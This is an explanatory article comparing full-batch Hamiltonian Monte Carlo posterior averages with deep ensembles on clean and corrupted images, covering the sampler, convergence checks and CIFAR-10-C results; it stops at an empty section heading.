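# Full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posteriors versus deep ensembles under covariate shift

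## Bayesian averaging, deep ensembles and shifted inputs

A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging over many settings of its weights, and each setting counts in proportion to how well it agrees with the training data and with a prior assumption about plausible weights. A deep ensemble also averages several networks, but each is trained in the ordinary way from a different random start. Researchers use both methods to get better predictions than a single trained network gives, and probabilities that more closely match the actual error rate. Researchers found in 2021 that which method performs better depends on whether the inputs resemble the training data. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate way of drawing weight settings from the Bayesian distribution.

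### The posterior and its average

The weights w of a network are the numbers that training adjusts. Given an image x, a classifier with weights w outputs a probability p(y | x, w) for every possible label y. The likelihood of w is the probability that the network assigns to all n training labels at once:

p(D | w) = p(y₁ | x₁, w) × p(y₂ | x₂, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

where D stands for the training data. The prior p(w) is a distribution over weights that the modeller fixes before seeing any data, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight with mean zero and some variance α². Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

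p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Nobody can compute the denominator for a modern network, but it is the same for every w, so sampling methods such as HMC need only the numerator.

A prediction for a new input then averages over all weight settings, each counted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The literature calls this the Bayesian model average; "posterior average" is the shorter name. The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so in practice one draws M weight settings w₁, …, w_M from the posterior and takes a plain mean:

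p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) × [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_M)]

If three draws give the label "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, so disagreement between the draws lowers the confidence of the prediction. The mean is taken over predictions; averaging the weights would produce a different network.

The argument for Bayesian averaging with neural networks is that the training data only weakly constrain the weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that if the posterior had one sharp peak, the average and a single well-trained network would predict almost the same thing. But in modern networks, many different weight settings fit the training set about equally well and disagree on new inputs. Averaging should help most in this situation.

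### The MAP solution and weight decay

Ordinary training looks for one weight setting. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution is the setting with the highest posterior density, or equivalently the one that maximises log p(D | w) + log p(w). For the Gaussian prior the second term is, up to a constant, −‖w‖²/(2α²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Finding the MAP solution therefore means minimising

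L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2α²), with L(w) = −log p(D | w)

L is the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier, and the other term penalises large weights. With a prior variance of 1/5, for instance, the penalty is 2.5‖w‖². A step of gradient descent with step size η on this objective is

w ← (1 − η/α²) w − η ∇L(w)

so every step multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one before the data have their effect. Hence the name weight decay. A weight that has no influence on the training loss feels only the shrinking factor and goes to zero. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, treat the MAP solution, which they approximate by stochastic gradient descent, as their model of classical training.

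The MAP solution is the peak of the posterior, but in high dimensions it can be far from a typical draw. For example, a Gaussian over a million weights, with variance 1/5 for each weight, has its peak at the origin, but nearly every draw lands about 447 units away (√(1,000,000/5)). The region near the peak has so little volume that it contains very little of the probability.

### Deep ensembles, and whether they are Bayesian

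Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the standard method for deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The method trains several networks of the same architecture on the whole training set, each with its own random initial weights and data ordering, and averages their predicted probabilities. They recommended using five networks and, optionally, training on slightly perturbed inputs. Giving each network a different random subsample of the data, as is common in other kinds of ensemble, made results worse in their experiments.

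Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. They argued that a posterior average assumes one weight setting is correct and covers several only because the data cannot yet identify it, whereas an ensemble combines models into one more powerful than any of its members. Wilson and Izmailov replied that this distinction fits some ensembles but not deep ones. The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and a training set, so they collapse onto a single hypothesis as data accumulate, just as the posterior does.

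The Bayesian reading is easy to write down. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, describe an ensemble of K networks as K MAP solutions, each a local peak of the posterior, and so as the approximation

p(w | D) ≈ (1/K) × [δ(w − w₁) + … + δ(w − w_K)]

where δ is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability at one place. Put this into the integral above and the ensemble's averaging rule drops out; *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) contains the same derivation. As an approximation it is crude. Every member gets weight 1/K, however much or little posterior probability surrounds it, and there is no width around any of the points.

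Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles can work despite being a crude approximation to the posterior, because accurate predictions don't require a faithful picture of it. Networks from the same basin (a region of weight space around one good solution) tend to make similar predictions, so a second draw from a basin adds little, while networks from different basins disagree in useful ways. On a small regression problem, they combined 200 HMC chains to get a near-exact posterior average. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to this average than variational inference did. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the weights by optimisation, and in their test it stayed within a single basin.

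Later papers continued the debate over whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) derives both kinds of method from one optimisation problem over probability distributions. It traces much of the difference between them to the regulariser, the term that holds the solution near a reference distribution such as the prior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) goes further and proves that an ensemble trained to maximum likelihood is an exact posterior average if the prior may be learned from the data. The proof uses the fact that the posterior equals the prior when every weight setting the prior allows fits the data equally well. The learned prior is a set of point masses on the trained solutions. This is very different from the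 broad Gaussian prior in the HMC experiments, so there is no reason to expect the ensemble and HMC averages to agree where the prior affects the predictions.

### Shifted inputs and unusual inputs

Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes from p_train(x) in training to p_test(x) at test time, while the conditional distribution of labels, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a network trained on clear photographs may be tested on foggy ones.

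Papers often use "out-of-distribution" performance to cover both prediction on shifted inputs and detection of inputs from unknown classes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) separates the two. A shifted input still belongs to one of the classes the network was trained on, so the prediction can be checked against the true label. If an input comes from a different dataset and belongs to none of those classes, no prediction can be right, and the best possible result is low confidence, which serves as a warning.

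Success at detecting unfamiliar images does not imply accuracy under shift. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tests whether confidence can separate CIFAR-10 test images from images in other datasets. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than a random image from the other dataset. Against photographs of house numbers (SVHN), the HMC average scored 0.881 and a deep ensemble 0.853. Against CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training data, the scores were 0.857 and 0.853. The HMC average was therefore slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, although it is much less accurate than the ensemble on corrupted ones.

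### Test sets and scores

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built corrupted versions of standard test sets by applying noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C is their corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The corruptions don't change an image's correct label. Networks must not train on them, because the benchmark tests how networks handle unfamiliar corruptions. The core benchmark has 15 types of corruption, and there are four extra types, one for each category. Averages from different papers are not exactly comparable because later authors chose different sets of corruptions. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types, and *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate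 Shift* reports 18.

MNIST-C does the same for MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black. Mu and Gilmer (2019) started with 31 corruptions and kept 15 that were varied and hard for networks but left the digit readable when they checked by eye. A typical example is a 7 with a dotted line across it. A simple convolutional network that scored 99.22% on clean digits averaged 91.21% on the corrupted ones, making about eleven times as many errors. Its accuracy ranged from 98.26% under shot noise (a grainy speckle) to 56.33% when the digit was moved away from the centre.

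Both kinds of test remain in use. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025), which studies an approximation to the posterior that takes less compute, includes tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 and on MNIST digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. The larger rotations may not count as covariate shift, because some rotated digits can no longer be told apart and their correct labels have arguably changed.

Three scores recur in this literature.

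- **Accuracy** is the share of inputs whose most probable label is correct: 90 right out of 100 is 90%.
- **Log-likelihood** is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and higher (closer to zero) is better. A probability of 0.8 on the correct label contributes −0.22, and a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6. Some papers flip the sign and report negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.
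- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, then 80 should be correct, in the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use; if only 65 are, the gap is 0.15. To compute ECE one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

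The scores can disagree, and each has a weakness. Accuracy doesn't take confidence into account. A few confident mistakes can make the log-likelihood much worse. ECE is the easiest score for a useless classifier to do well on. A classifier that gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 0.1 for every image would have perfect calibration on the balanced test set and an accuracy of 10%. A low ECE under shift therefore means little without the accuracy.

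### What researchers expected before 2021

Experiments supported the expectation that Bayesian averaging would help under shift. Ovadia and colleagues compared a range of methods on images, text and advertising data as the inputs became steadily less like the training set. Every method lost accuracy and calibration as the shift grew. Ensembles of ten networks held up best on most of the tasks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and five members gave most of the benefit. Size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium and strong shift. Rescaling a single network's confidence using held-out clean data, a popular fix that takes little compute, worked on clean test images but failed as the shift increased.

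The MNIST result looked even more encouraging for Bayesian methods. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but, by a clear margin, the best probabilities on strongly shifted ones. Overall, methods that average over several explanations of the data seemed to degrade less under shift than methods that use only one.

Wilson and Izmailov then extended deep ensembles towards a fuller Bayesian average with MultiSWAG. The method starts from several independently trained networks, fits a Gaussian around each solution using the path that stochastic gradient descent takes there, and draws 20 networks from each Gaussian. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it had better log-likelihood than deep ensembles, especially on the most heavily corrupted images. They also argued that broad Gaussian priors, combined with a sensible architecture, already favour reasonable functions. On clean CIFAR-10,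 they found that increasing the prior variance past a certain point barely changed the results.

Nobody had yet tested anything close to the exact posterior on a practical network, so the expectation that it would do best was an extrapolation. It was based on earlier results in which a single network did worst, an ensemble did better, and an ensemble that also averaged over weights near each member did better still. Those gains came from particular approximations, and may have come from the ways the approximations differed from the posterior. Later work also qualified the claim that averaging around each member helps. Jordahn and colleagues compared ensembles of up to 20 members and found that plain ensembles outperformed ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks on ordinary test data once the ensembles were large enough. The Bayesian versions kept a slight lead on out-of-distribution measures,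 but for the CIFAR-10 networks the out-of-distribution images came from SVHN and CIFAR-100, so the lead concerns unfamiliar classes and not corrupted versions of familiar ones.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned in 2016 that even an exact posterior average is not guaranteed to be robust when the test domain changes, and that priors chosen for convenience can produce unreasonable uncertainty. They made the point in a sentence or two and ran no experiment to test it.

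In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues found that an average over accurate HMC posterior samples beat a deep ensemble of 50 networks on clean CIFAR-10 test images. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, the same average did worse than the ensemble, and when the corruption was severe, it did worse than a single conventionally trained network.

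## How the posterior was sampled, and whether the sampler converged

The 2021 comparison tests Bayesian averaging only if the HMC samples come, at least approximately, from the posterior. If they don't, the poor results on corrupted images might come from the sampler. In theory, HMC samples the posterior if it runs for long enough, but researchers disagree about how close the 2021 run came.

### One iteration of HMC

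HMC treats the weight vector w as the position of a moving particle, with potential energy

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

which is low where the posterior density is high. The particle also has a momentum m, with one entry for each weight, and its total energy is

H(w, m) = U(w) + ½‖m‖²

Starting from random weights, the algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Draw a fresh momentum m from a standard Gaussian, independently for each weight.
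2. Let the particle move for a fixed time τ. A computer can only approximate this motion, so it takes many small "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. In each one it updates m ← m − (Δ/2)∇U(w), then w ← w + Δm, then m ← m − (Δ/2)∇U(w) again.
3. Call the end point (w′, m′) and accept w′ with probability min{1, exp(H(w, m) − H(w′, m′))}. After a rejection the chain stays at w, which counts as the next sample.

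The last step is the Metropolis–Hastings correction. In *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) write it as the joint density of weights and momentum at the end point divided by the same density at the start. Exact motion would conserve energy, so the chain would accept every proposal. Leapfrog steps make small errors, and the correction removes the bias they would cause. It works because leapfrog motion preserves volume and reversing the momentum makes it retrace its path exactly. A chain that has reached the posterior therefore keeps sampling from it, and over a long enough run spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

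The pseudocode in the paper by Izmailov and colleagues misprints this acceptance rule. It divides log densities where it should divide densities, and it misplaces the factor of one half. The program they ran can't have contained this mistake, because with hundreds of thousands of weights the printed rule would reject practically every proposal, and their program accepted most.

"Full-batch" means every gradient ∇U uses the whole training set. The gradient at the end of one leapfrog step is also the gradient at the start of the next, so each step requires one pass over the data.

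### The trajectory length

When the trajectory length τ is short, each sample lands close to the previous one and the chain explores slowly, but a long τ requires a lot of computation per sample. Izmailov and colleagues set τ = πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. This value comes from a case with an exact solution.

Take a single weight and ignore the data, so that only the Gaussian prior acts on it. Then U(w) = w²/(2α²), and the equations of motion are

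dw/dt = m and dm/dt = −w/α²

These describe a mass on a spring, or harmonic oscillator, with period 2πα. The solution is

w(t) = w(0) cos(t/α) + α m(0) sin(t/α)

After a quarter of a period, t = πα/2, the cosine is zero and the sine is one, so w = α m(0), which does not depend on the old weight. Since m(0) is a standard Gaussian, the new weight is an independent draw from the prior. Running for twice as long would be worse, because after half a period the weight is −w(0), which depends entirely on its starting value.

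The argument is only a guide, because a network's posterior differs from its prior. Izmailov and colleagues defend it by noting that the prior sets the posterior's scale for most weights. They found that most weights had standard deviations close to the prior's across the HMC samples. They also varied the trajectory length τ directly, and longer trajectories gave better accuracy and log-likelihood. Earlier attempts at full-batch HMC on neural networks had generally used no more than 100 leapfrog steps per sample.

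### Settings and cost

The step size Δ must be small enough to keep the simulated motion accurate. Izmailov and colleagues ran 50 iterations at each of four step sizes on CIFAR-10, recording the acceptance probability but keeping every proposal. The average probability was 72.2% at 10⁻⁵, 46.3% at 5×10⁻⁵, 22.2% at 10⁻⁴ and 12.5% at 5×10⁻⁴. They chose 10⁻⁵. At that rate, a little over a quarter of the iterations in a chain reject the proposal and add no new weight setting.

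With a prior variance of 1/5, α is about 0.447 and τ is about 0.7025. Dividing τ by the step size gives 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample, each requiring one pass over the training set. Each of the three chains ran for 290 iterations. The researchers discarded the first 50 as burn-in, to let the chain move away from its random starting weights, and kept the other 240. Together, the chains took 3 × 290 × 70,248, or about 61 million, passes. (The paper's table of settings gives 50 million, which matches the kept samples alone.) The deep ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000 passes, about 2,400 times fewer.

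| Data set | Prior variance | Leapfrog steps per sample | Iterations per chain (discarded + kept) | Passes over the data, three chains | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/5 | 70,248 | 50 + 240 | 61 million | about 1 hour |
| CIFAR-100 | 1/5 | 70,248 | 50 + 40 | 19 million | about 1 hour |
| IMDB film reviews | 1/40 | 24,836 | 50 + 400 | 34 million | 105 seconds |

The sampler ran on a cluster of 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Each chip held an equal share of the training images and computed its part of every gradient. To make the shares equal, the researchers cut the CIFAR training sets from 50,000 images to 40,960, or 80 per chip, and trained the competing methods on the same subset. The cluster could run up to three chains at once. At an hour per sample, 290 iterations take about twelve days.

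They also adapted the image network, a 20-layer residual network called ResNet-20-FRN, to suit the sampler. Batch normalization rescales activations using all the images in a batch, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others, so they replaced it with a version that treats each image separately. They replaced the usual ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth one called Swish, because a smoother density raised the acceptance rate. They also didn't use data augmentation, which trains on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, because it would make the posterior density itself random.

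HMC's performance seems to depend a good deal on its trajectory length and step size. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) ran HMC on small regression problems in *Connecting the Dots*. With fixed settings, its chains beat a linear model in only 1% of experiments. A variant that tunes its own trajectory length and step size did much better.

### What R-hat measures

The standard check on a sampler is to run several chains from different starting points and ask whether they end up sampling the same thing. R-hat, written R̂, puts a number on this. One picks a quantity to follow, such as a single weight or the probability that the network gives to "frog" for a certain image. Let W be the average variance of that quantity inside a chain, and V the variance of the chain means. For M chains of N samples each, the formula that Izmailov and colleagues used simplifies to

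R̂ = (N − 1)/N + ((M + 1)/M) × V/W

If all chains have the same mean, V is zero and R̂ is about 1. If each chain is stuck in its own region, the chain means differ by more than the samples vary within each chain, and R̂ is large. With three chains of 240 samples, R̂ passes 1.1 when V exceeds about 8% of W, which is when the standard deviation of the chain means exceeds about 0.28 of the standard deviation within a chain.

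On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images had an R̂ below 1.1, and on IMDB about 98% did. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and ten classes, so roughly 9,000 probabilities had an R̂ of 1.1 or higher. Convergence was worse for individual weights. Most had an R̂ close to 1, but some had very large values, and Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the chains were sampling from different distributions in weight space.

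The cut-off of 1.1 drew criticism in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a thread on the forum of the statistical software Stan, where one contributor pointed out that Stan's documentation recommends 1.05 and newer work recommends 1.01. Part of the gap arises because most authors take the square root of the variance ratio, as *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) explains, and the formula above does not. With the square root, the cut-off of 1.1 becomes √1.1, or about 1.05, which meets the documentation's standard but is still looser than 1.01.

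Izmailov and colleagues also looked for trends over time. On IMDB, the samples' performance did not depend on how many early iterations they discarded. On CIFAR-10, it rose slowly and levelled off at about 50 iterations, so they set the burn-in there. In a toy regression problem, two chains from different starting points gave almost identical predictions. They concede that nobody can prove convergence, because the sampler may have missed a region holding most of the posterior probability, but say they found no evidence of poor mixing in the space of predictions. That is generous, given that 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities were above the cut-off.

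### Why large weight-space values prove little

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. The prior treats all weights in a layer alike, so the posterior density stays the same too. A layer of 16 units has 16! possible orderings, about 21 trillion. With some activation functions, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) describes how these symmetries create many equally likely modes (peaks of the posterior) that can trap a chain.

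Two chains that settle into different orderings of the hidden units will have different individual weights but make the same predictions. R̂ on the weights is then large even though nothing of practical importance has gone wrong. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* therefore computes R̂ only on quantities that relabelling can't change, such as the log-likelihood. *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same problem with another sampler. R̂ on the first-layer weights stays far above 1 even after the sampler has reached equilibrium, so the paper uses the network's outputs on test data instead.

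Low R̂ values on the weights are also weak evidence of convergence. A weight that has no effect on the fit keeps its prior distribution in every chain, as one contributor to the Stan thread noted, so it gets a good R̂ automatically. Sommer and colleagues found that the variance within a chain was larger in the middle layers of their networks, which lowers R̂ there, so an average over all weights can make the chains look converged when they are not.

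Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the 2021 study, described in the thread how he pictures the posterior. The weight settings that fit the training data run like veins in marble through the thin shell where nearly all draws from the prior land. They are spread evenly because of relabelling and because so many different settings fit. A chain that mixed perfectly would visit all the veins and give a good R̂ on the weights, but the HMC chains did not mix that well. Hoffman granted that relabelling can't be the only reason the chains fell short, because if it were, R̂ on the predictions would have been good everywhere. He was still not sure that anyone, including his own group, had drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite-width network.

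### Do the chains favour small regions?

The weight-space results also raise a more serious objection, that the chains may visit regions of weight space in the wrong proportions. A correct sampler visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so it should visit a large region more often than a small one of the same density. Many weight settings can compute the same function, and simple functions, which tend to generalize well, plausibly occupy far more volume than complicated ones. Good mixing in predictions doesn't guarantee that the proportions are right. If the chains move between regions in a way that doesn't depend on their size, they will over-represent small regions that generalize poorly. On this view, the finding that Bayesian averages generalize worse than ordinary training comes from a faulty sampler.

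The first problem with this objection is that the HMC average fell behind only on corrupted images. If the sampler had visited too many regions that generalize poorly, the average should have suffered on clean images too, unless there is some reason it would not. Single HMC samples do tend to be less accurate than single trained networks, but even a correct sampler would produce samples that fit the training data less well than the MAP solution, because typical draws lie far from the posterior's peak.

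The proposed mechanism also conflicts with how HMC works. Suppose region A holds 90% of the posterior probability and region B holds 10%. The accept/reject rule makes a crossing from B to A nine times as likely as a crossing from A to B, so a chain that crosses often will spend about 90% of its time in A, however small B is. Errors arise when a chain crosses rarely or never, because its time in each region then depends on where it started. Izmailov and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that a single chain crosses between isolated modes. Any bias would then favour regions that are easy to reach from random starting weights in 50 iterations. Nobody has shown that such regions are unusually small, and I would expect large regions to be easier to reach.

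However, the objection is correct that agreement between predictions is a weaker test than agreement between weights. The test is even weaker when all the predictions are for clean images.

### Disagreement on corrupted images

The R̂ values above come from ordinary test sets, while the disputed result concerns corrupted ones. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) checked the chains on CIFAR-10-C, using the HMC samples that the 2021 team had released. They averaged the predictions within each chain and counted the images on which all three chains chose the same label. The chains agreed on 90% of the clean test images, but on less than 60% for some corruptions.

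Three finite chains would disagree a little even if they all sampled correctly. To estimate how much, Sharma and colleagues built artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. These agreed on more than 94% of images for every corruption. The real chains differed in accuracy by up to 8 percentage points under the strongest corruption, and the second chain was less robust than the other two on all the corruptions they examined. They concluded that the chains do not faithfully represent the posterior's predictions, and that more chains would probably find regions the first three had missed.

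Resampling understates the expected disagreement because it treats successive samples in a chain as independent when they may be correlated. But such correlation would also mean that the chain covers too little of the posterior. The check is the best direct evidence of whether the sampler converged, and it counts against convergence where the claim about robustness most depends on it.

Later work has mostly assumed that the problem exists. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, cite Sharma and colleagues on how slowly a chain explores. Izmailov, who had led the 2021 study, and his co-authors started every posterior sample from its own random initialization, using a sampler that needs less computation. Their samples are independent, but the share that falls in each region is not guaranteed to match that region's posterior probability, because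 it depends on how often a random initialization leads there.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that error from starting points and from having too few samples usually outweighs error from finite step sizes. If so, the accept/reject correction, which distinguishes HMC from samplers that need less computation, removes one of the smaller errors, and three chains are few. Sommer and colleagues see a benefit in disagreement between chains. In their regression experiments, networks with well-calibrated predictions had chains that differed substantially, and pooling them helped. They prefer to check each chain separately, for example by splitting it into four parts and computing R̂ between them. This can show that a chain has stabilized, but not that it has explored the whole posterior.

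Newer samplers still have trouble converging. The one in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reaches effective sample sizes (the number of independent draws that would be equally informative) similar to or slightly higher than those of 2021, and its convergence values remain clearly above both 1.1 and 1.01. The HMC average's success on clean images does not prove that the chains had converged, because accuracy can level off before a chain has finished mixing. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), the test error of several chains was close to its final value while their estimate of the noise in the data was still mixing.

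This matters less for the 2021 result's comparison with the deep ensemble than for its comparison with a single ordinary network. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, the accuracy of the HMC chains had a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, while the deep ensemble was about 6 points more accurate than HMC. A different choice among chains like these would not close that gap. The comparison with the single network is much less secure because its average accuracy was practically level with HMC's.

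All three chains started in the same way and used the same settings, so they could still share a bias that more chains of the same kind would not reveal. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* gives a separate argument that does not rely on the sampler. It proves that, under the exact posterior, weights that the training data do not constrain keep their prior distribution.

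## Accuracy on clean and corrupted images

For the 2021 benchmark, Izmailov and colleagues gave every method the same 20-layer network and the same 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images, without data augmentation. The HMC average used 720 samples. They compared it with four other methods:

- a single network, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 500 passes over the data
- a deep ensemble of 50 such networks
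- mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate Gaussian to every weight, here starting from a trained network and averaging 50 draws
- stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that adds noise to ordinary small-batch gradient steps and skips HMC's accept/reject correction

The shift test used 16 of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at all five intensities, giving 80 altered copies of the 10,000-image test set. Each method was tuned for accuracy on held-out clean images, so none gained an advantage from tuning on corrupted ones.

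### Accuracy

The table gives the mean accuracy over three runs, in per cent, with the standard deviation. The CIFAR-10-C column averages over all corruptions and intensities.

| Method | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 ± 0.25 | 70.91 ± 0.93 | 18.7 |
| SGLD | 89.32 ± 0.23 | 78.80 ± 0.17 | 10.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49 ± 0.10 | 76.99 ± 0.39 | 11.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45 ± 0.27 | 75.40 ± 0.34 | 11.1 |
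| Single SGD network | 83.44 ± 1.14 | 71.04 ± 1.80 | 12.4 |

HMC correctly classifies about 115 more images than the deep ensemble per 10,000 clean images, but about 608 fewer per 10,000 corrupted images. Corruption doubles the ensemble's error rate, from 11.5% to 23.0%, and nearly triples HMC's, from 10.4% to 29.1%.

The HMC row appears to describe the three chains individually. In *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022) pooled the 2021 team's released samples from all three chains. The pooled average scored 90.68% on clean images and 71.05% on corrupted ones. Tripling the number of samples therefore added about one point on clean images and almost nothing on corrupted ones, so a shortage of samples alone is unlikely to explain HMC's poor performance under shift.

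On CIFAR-10-C, HMC and the single network are both clearly well behind the other three methods. Izmailov and colleagues describe HMC as the worst, but its average differs from the single network's by only 0.13 points, far less than the variation between runs of either method. With all the samples pooled, the two are practically tied.

Despite the tie, HMC leads the single network by about six points on clean images. This lead shrinks as the corruption gets stronger, and at high intensities the single network is ahead. On these figures, anyone who expects only mild corruption would still prefer HMC to a single network.

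The most extreme published gap between HMC and the MAP solution (the single trained network) is on pixelation, which turns the picture into coarse blocks. At the highest intensity, HMC classified 44% of the images correctly and the MAP solution 69%. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, the follow-up paper by Izmailov and colleagues, highlights this case and notes that a person can still clearly recognize the objects. The average over all corruptions shows no such gap between the two methods.

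Noise and blur reduced HMC's accuracy the most in this network. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the corruptions separately and found poor accuracy on most of them, with a few exceptions that they do not name in the text. In their later tests with small networks on MNIST, HMC held up best when the digits were sheared, scaled, rotated or shifted. Any explanation therefore has to account for why some changes to an image hurt HMC badly and others hardly at all.

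### Clean accuracy is a poor guide here

Models that are more accurate on clean test images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too, which the follow-up paper gives as one reason the HMC result is surprising. The accuracies of SGLD and HMC differ by only 0.3 points on clean images but by nearly eight points on corrupted ones. Both methods averaged predictions over hundreds of weight settings and used a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5.

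In a second comparison of this kind, Balabanov and colleagues trained ensembles of 50 networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and kept the dropout on when making predictions. They set the dropout rate to make the ensemble resemble HMC rather than to maximize accuracy. The ensemble's accuracy was close to HMC's on clean images, at 90.82%, but about five points higher on corrupted ones, at 76.32%. A method can therefore match HMC's accuracy on clean images without sharing its weakness on corrupted ones.

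Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior much more crudely than HMC does, yet it was 4.5 points more accurate on corrupted images. From such results, Izmailov and colleagues suggested that when an approximate Bayesian method does well on corrupted data, this may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly. The earlier evidence for Bayesian robustness would then be evidence of poor approximation instead. The table is consistent with this suggestion but cannot establish it, because it covers only a handful of methods on one data set, and those methods differ in many ways besides their closeness to the posterior.

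### Log-likelihood and calibration

Balabanov and colleagues computed the log-likelihood and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the pooled HMC average and compared them with those of their own deep ensemble of 50 networks. They trained this ensemble somewhat differently from the one in the table above, so its accuracy is a little higher. They also tested the methods on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on its corrupted version, CIFAR-100-C.

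| Test images | Method | Accuracy (%) | Log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HMC | 90.68 | −0.307 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 88.82 | −0.339 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10-C | HMC | 71.05 | −0.879 | 0.079 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Deep ensemble | 78.48 | −0.647 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-100 | HMC | 67.39 | −1.205 | 0.131 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 62.84 | −1.477 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-100-C | HMC | 42.10 | −2.610 | 0.113 |
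| CIFAR-100-C | Deep ensemble | 49.33 | −2.067 | 0.115 |

The log-likelihoods follow the same pattern as the accuracies. On corrupted images, HMC's log-likelihood of −0.879 means that it gave the correct label a geometric mean probability of exp(−0.879), or 0.42, compared with 0.52 for the ensemble. On clean CIFAR-10 images, HMC was ahead, with 0.74 against 0.71. So HMC makes more mistakes than the ensemble on corrupted images, and its predictions are not uncertain enough to make up for them.

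The calibration results are more mixed. On CIFAR-10, HMC has about twice the ensemble's calibration error on both clean and corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, HMC is better calibrated than the ensemble on clean images. On corrupted images, the two are equally well calibrated, although HMC is seven points less accurate.

Corruption lowers HMC's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 25 points, but it also lowers the calibration error, from 0.131 to 0.113. Under-confidence may explain the drop in calibration error. Izmailov and colleagues found that every method except the single network had lower confidence than accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. If corruption cut a hypothetical method's accuracy from 67% to 50% and its average confidence from 54% to 48%, the gap between them would shrink from 13 points to 2.

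HMC compares better with a single network on calibration error and log-likelihood than on accuracy. The single network was heavily over-confident and had the worst calibration error on all the clean image and text tests. On corrupted images, calibration results varied by corruption, and no method was clearly the worst. Even at the highest corruption intensity, HMC's average log-likelihood was only slightly below the single network's, probably because the single network's many confident mistakes lower its log-likelihood and offset part of its advantage in accuracy.

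### Limits of the benchmark

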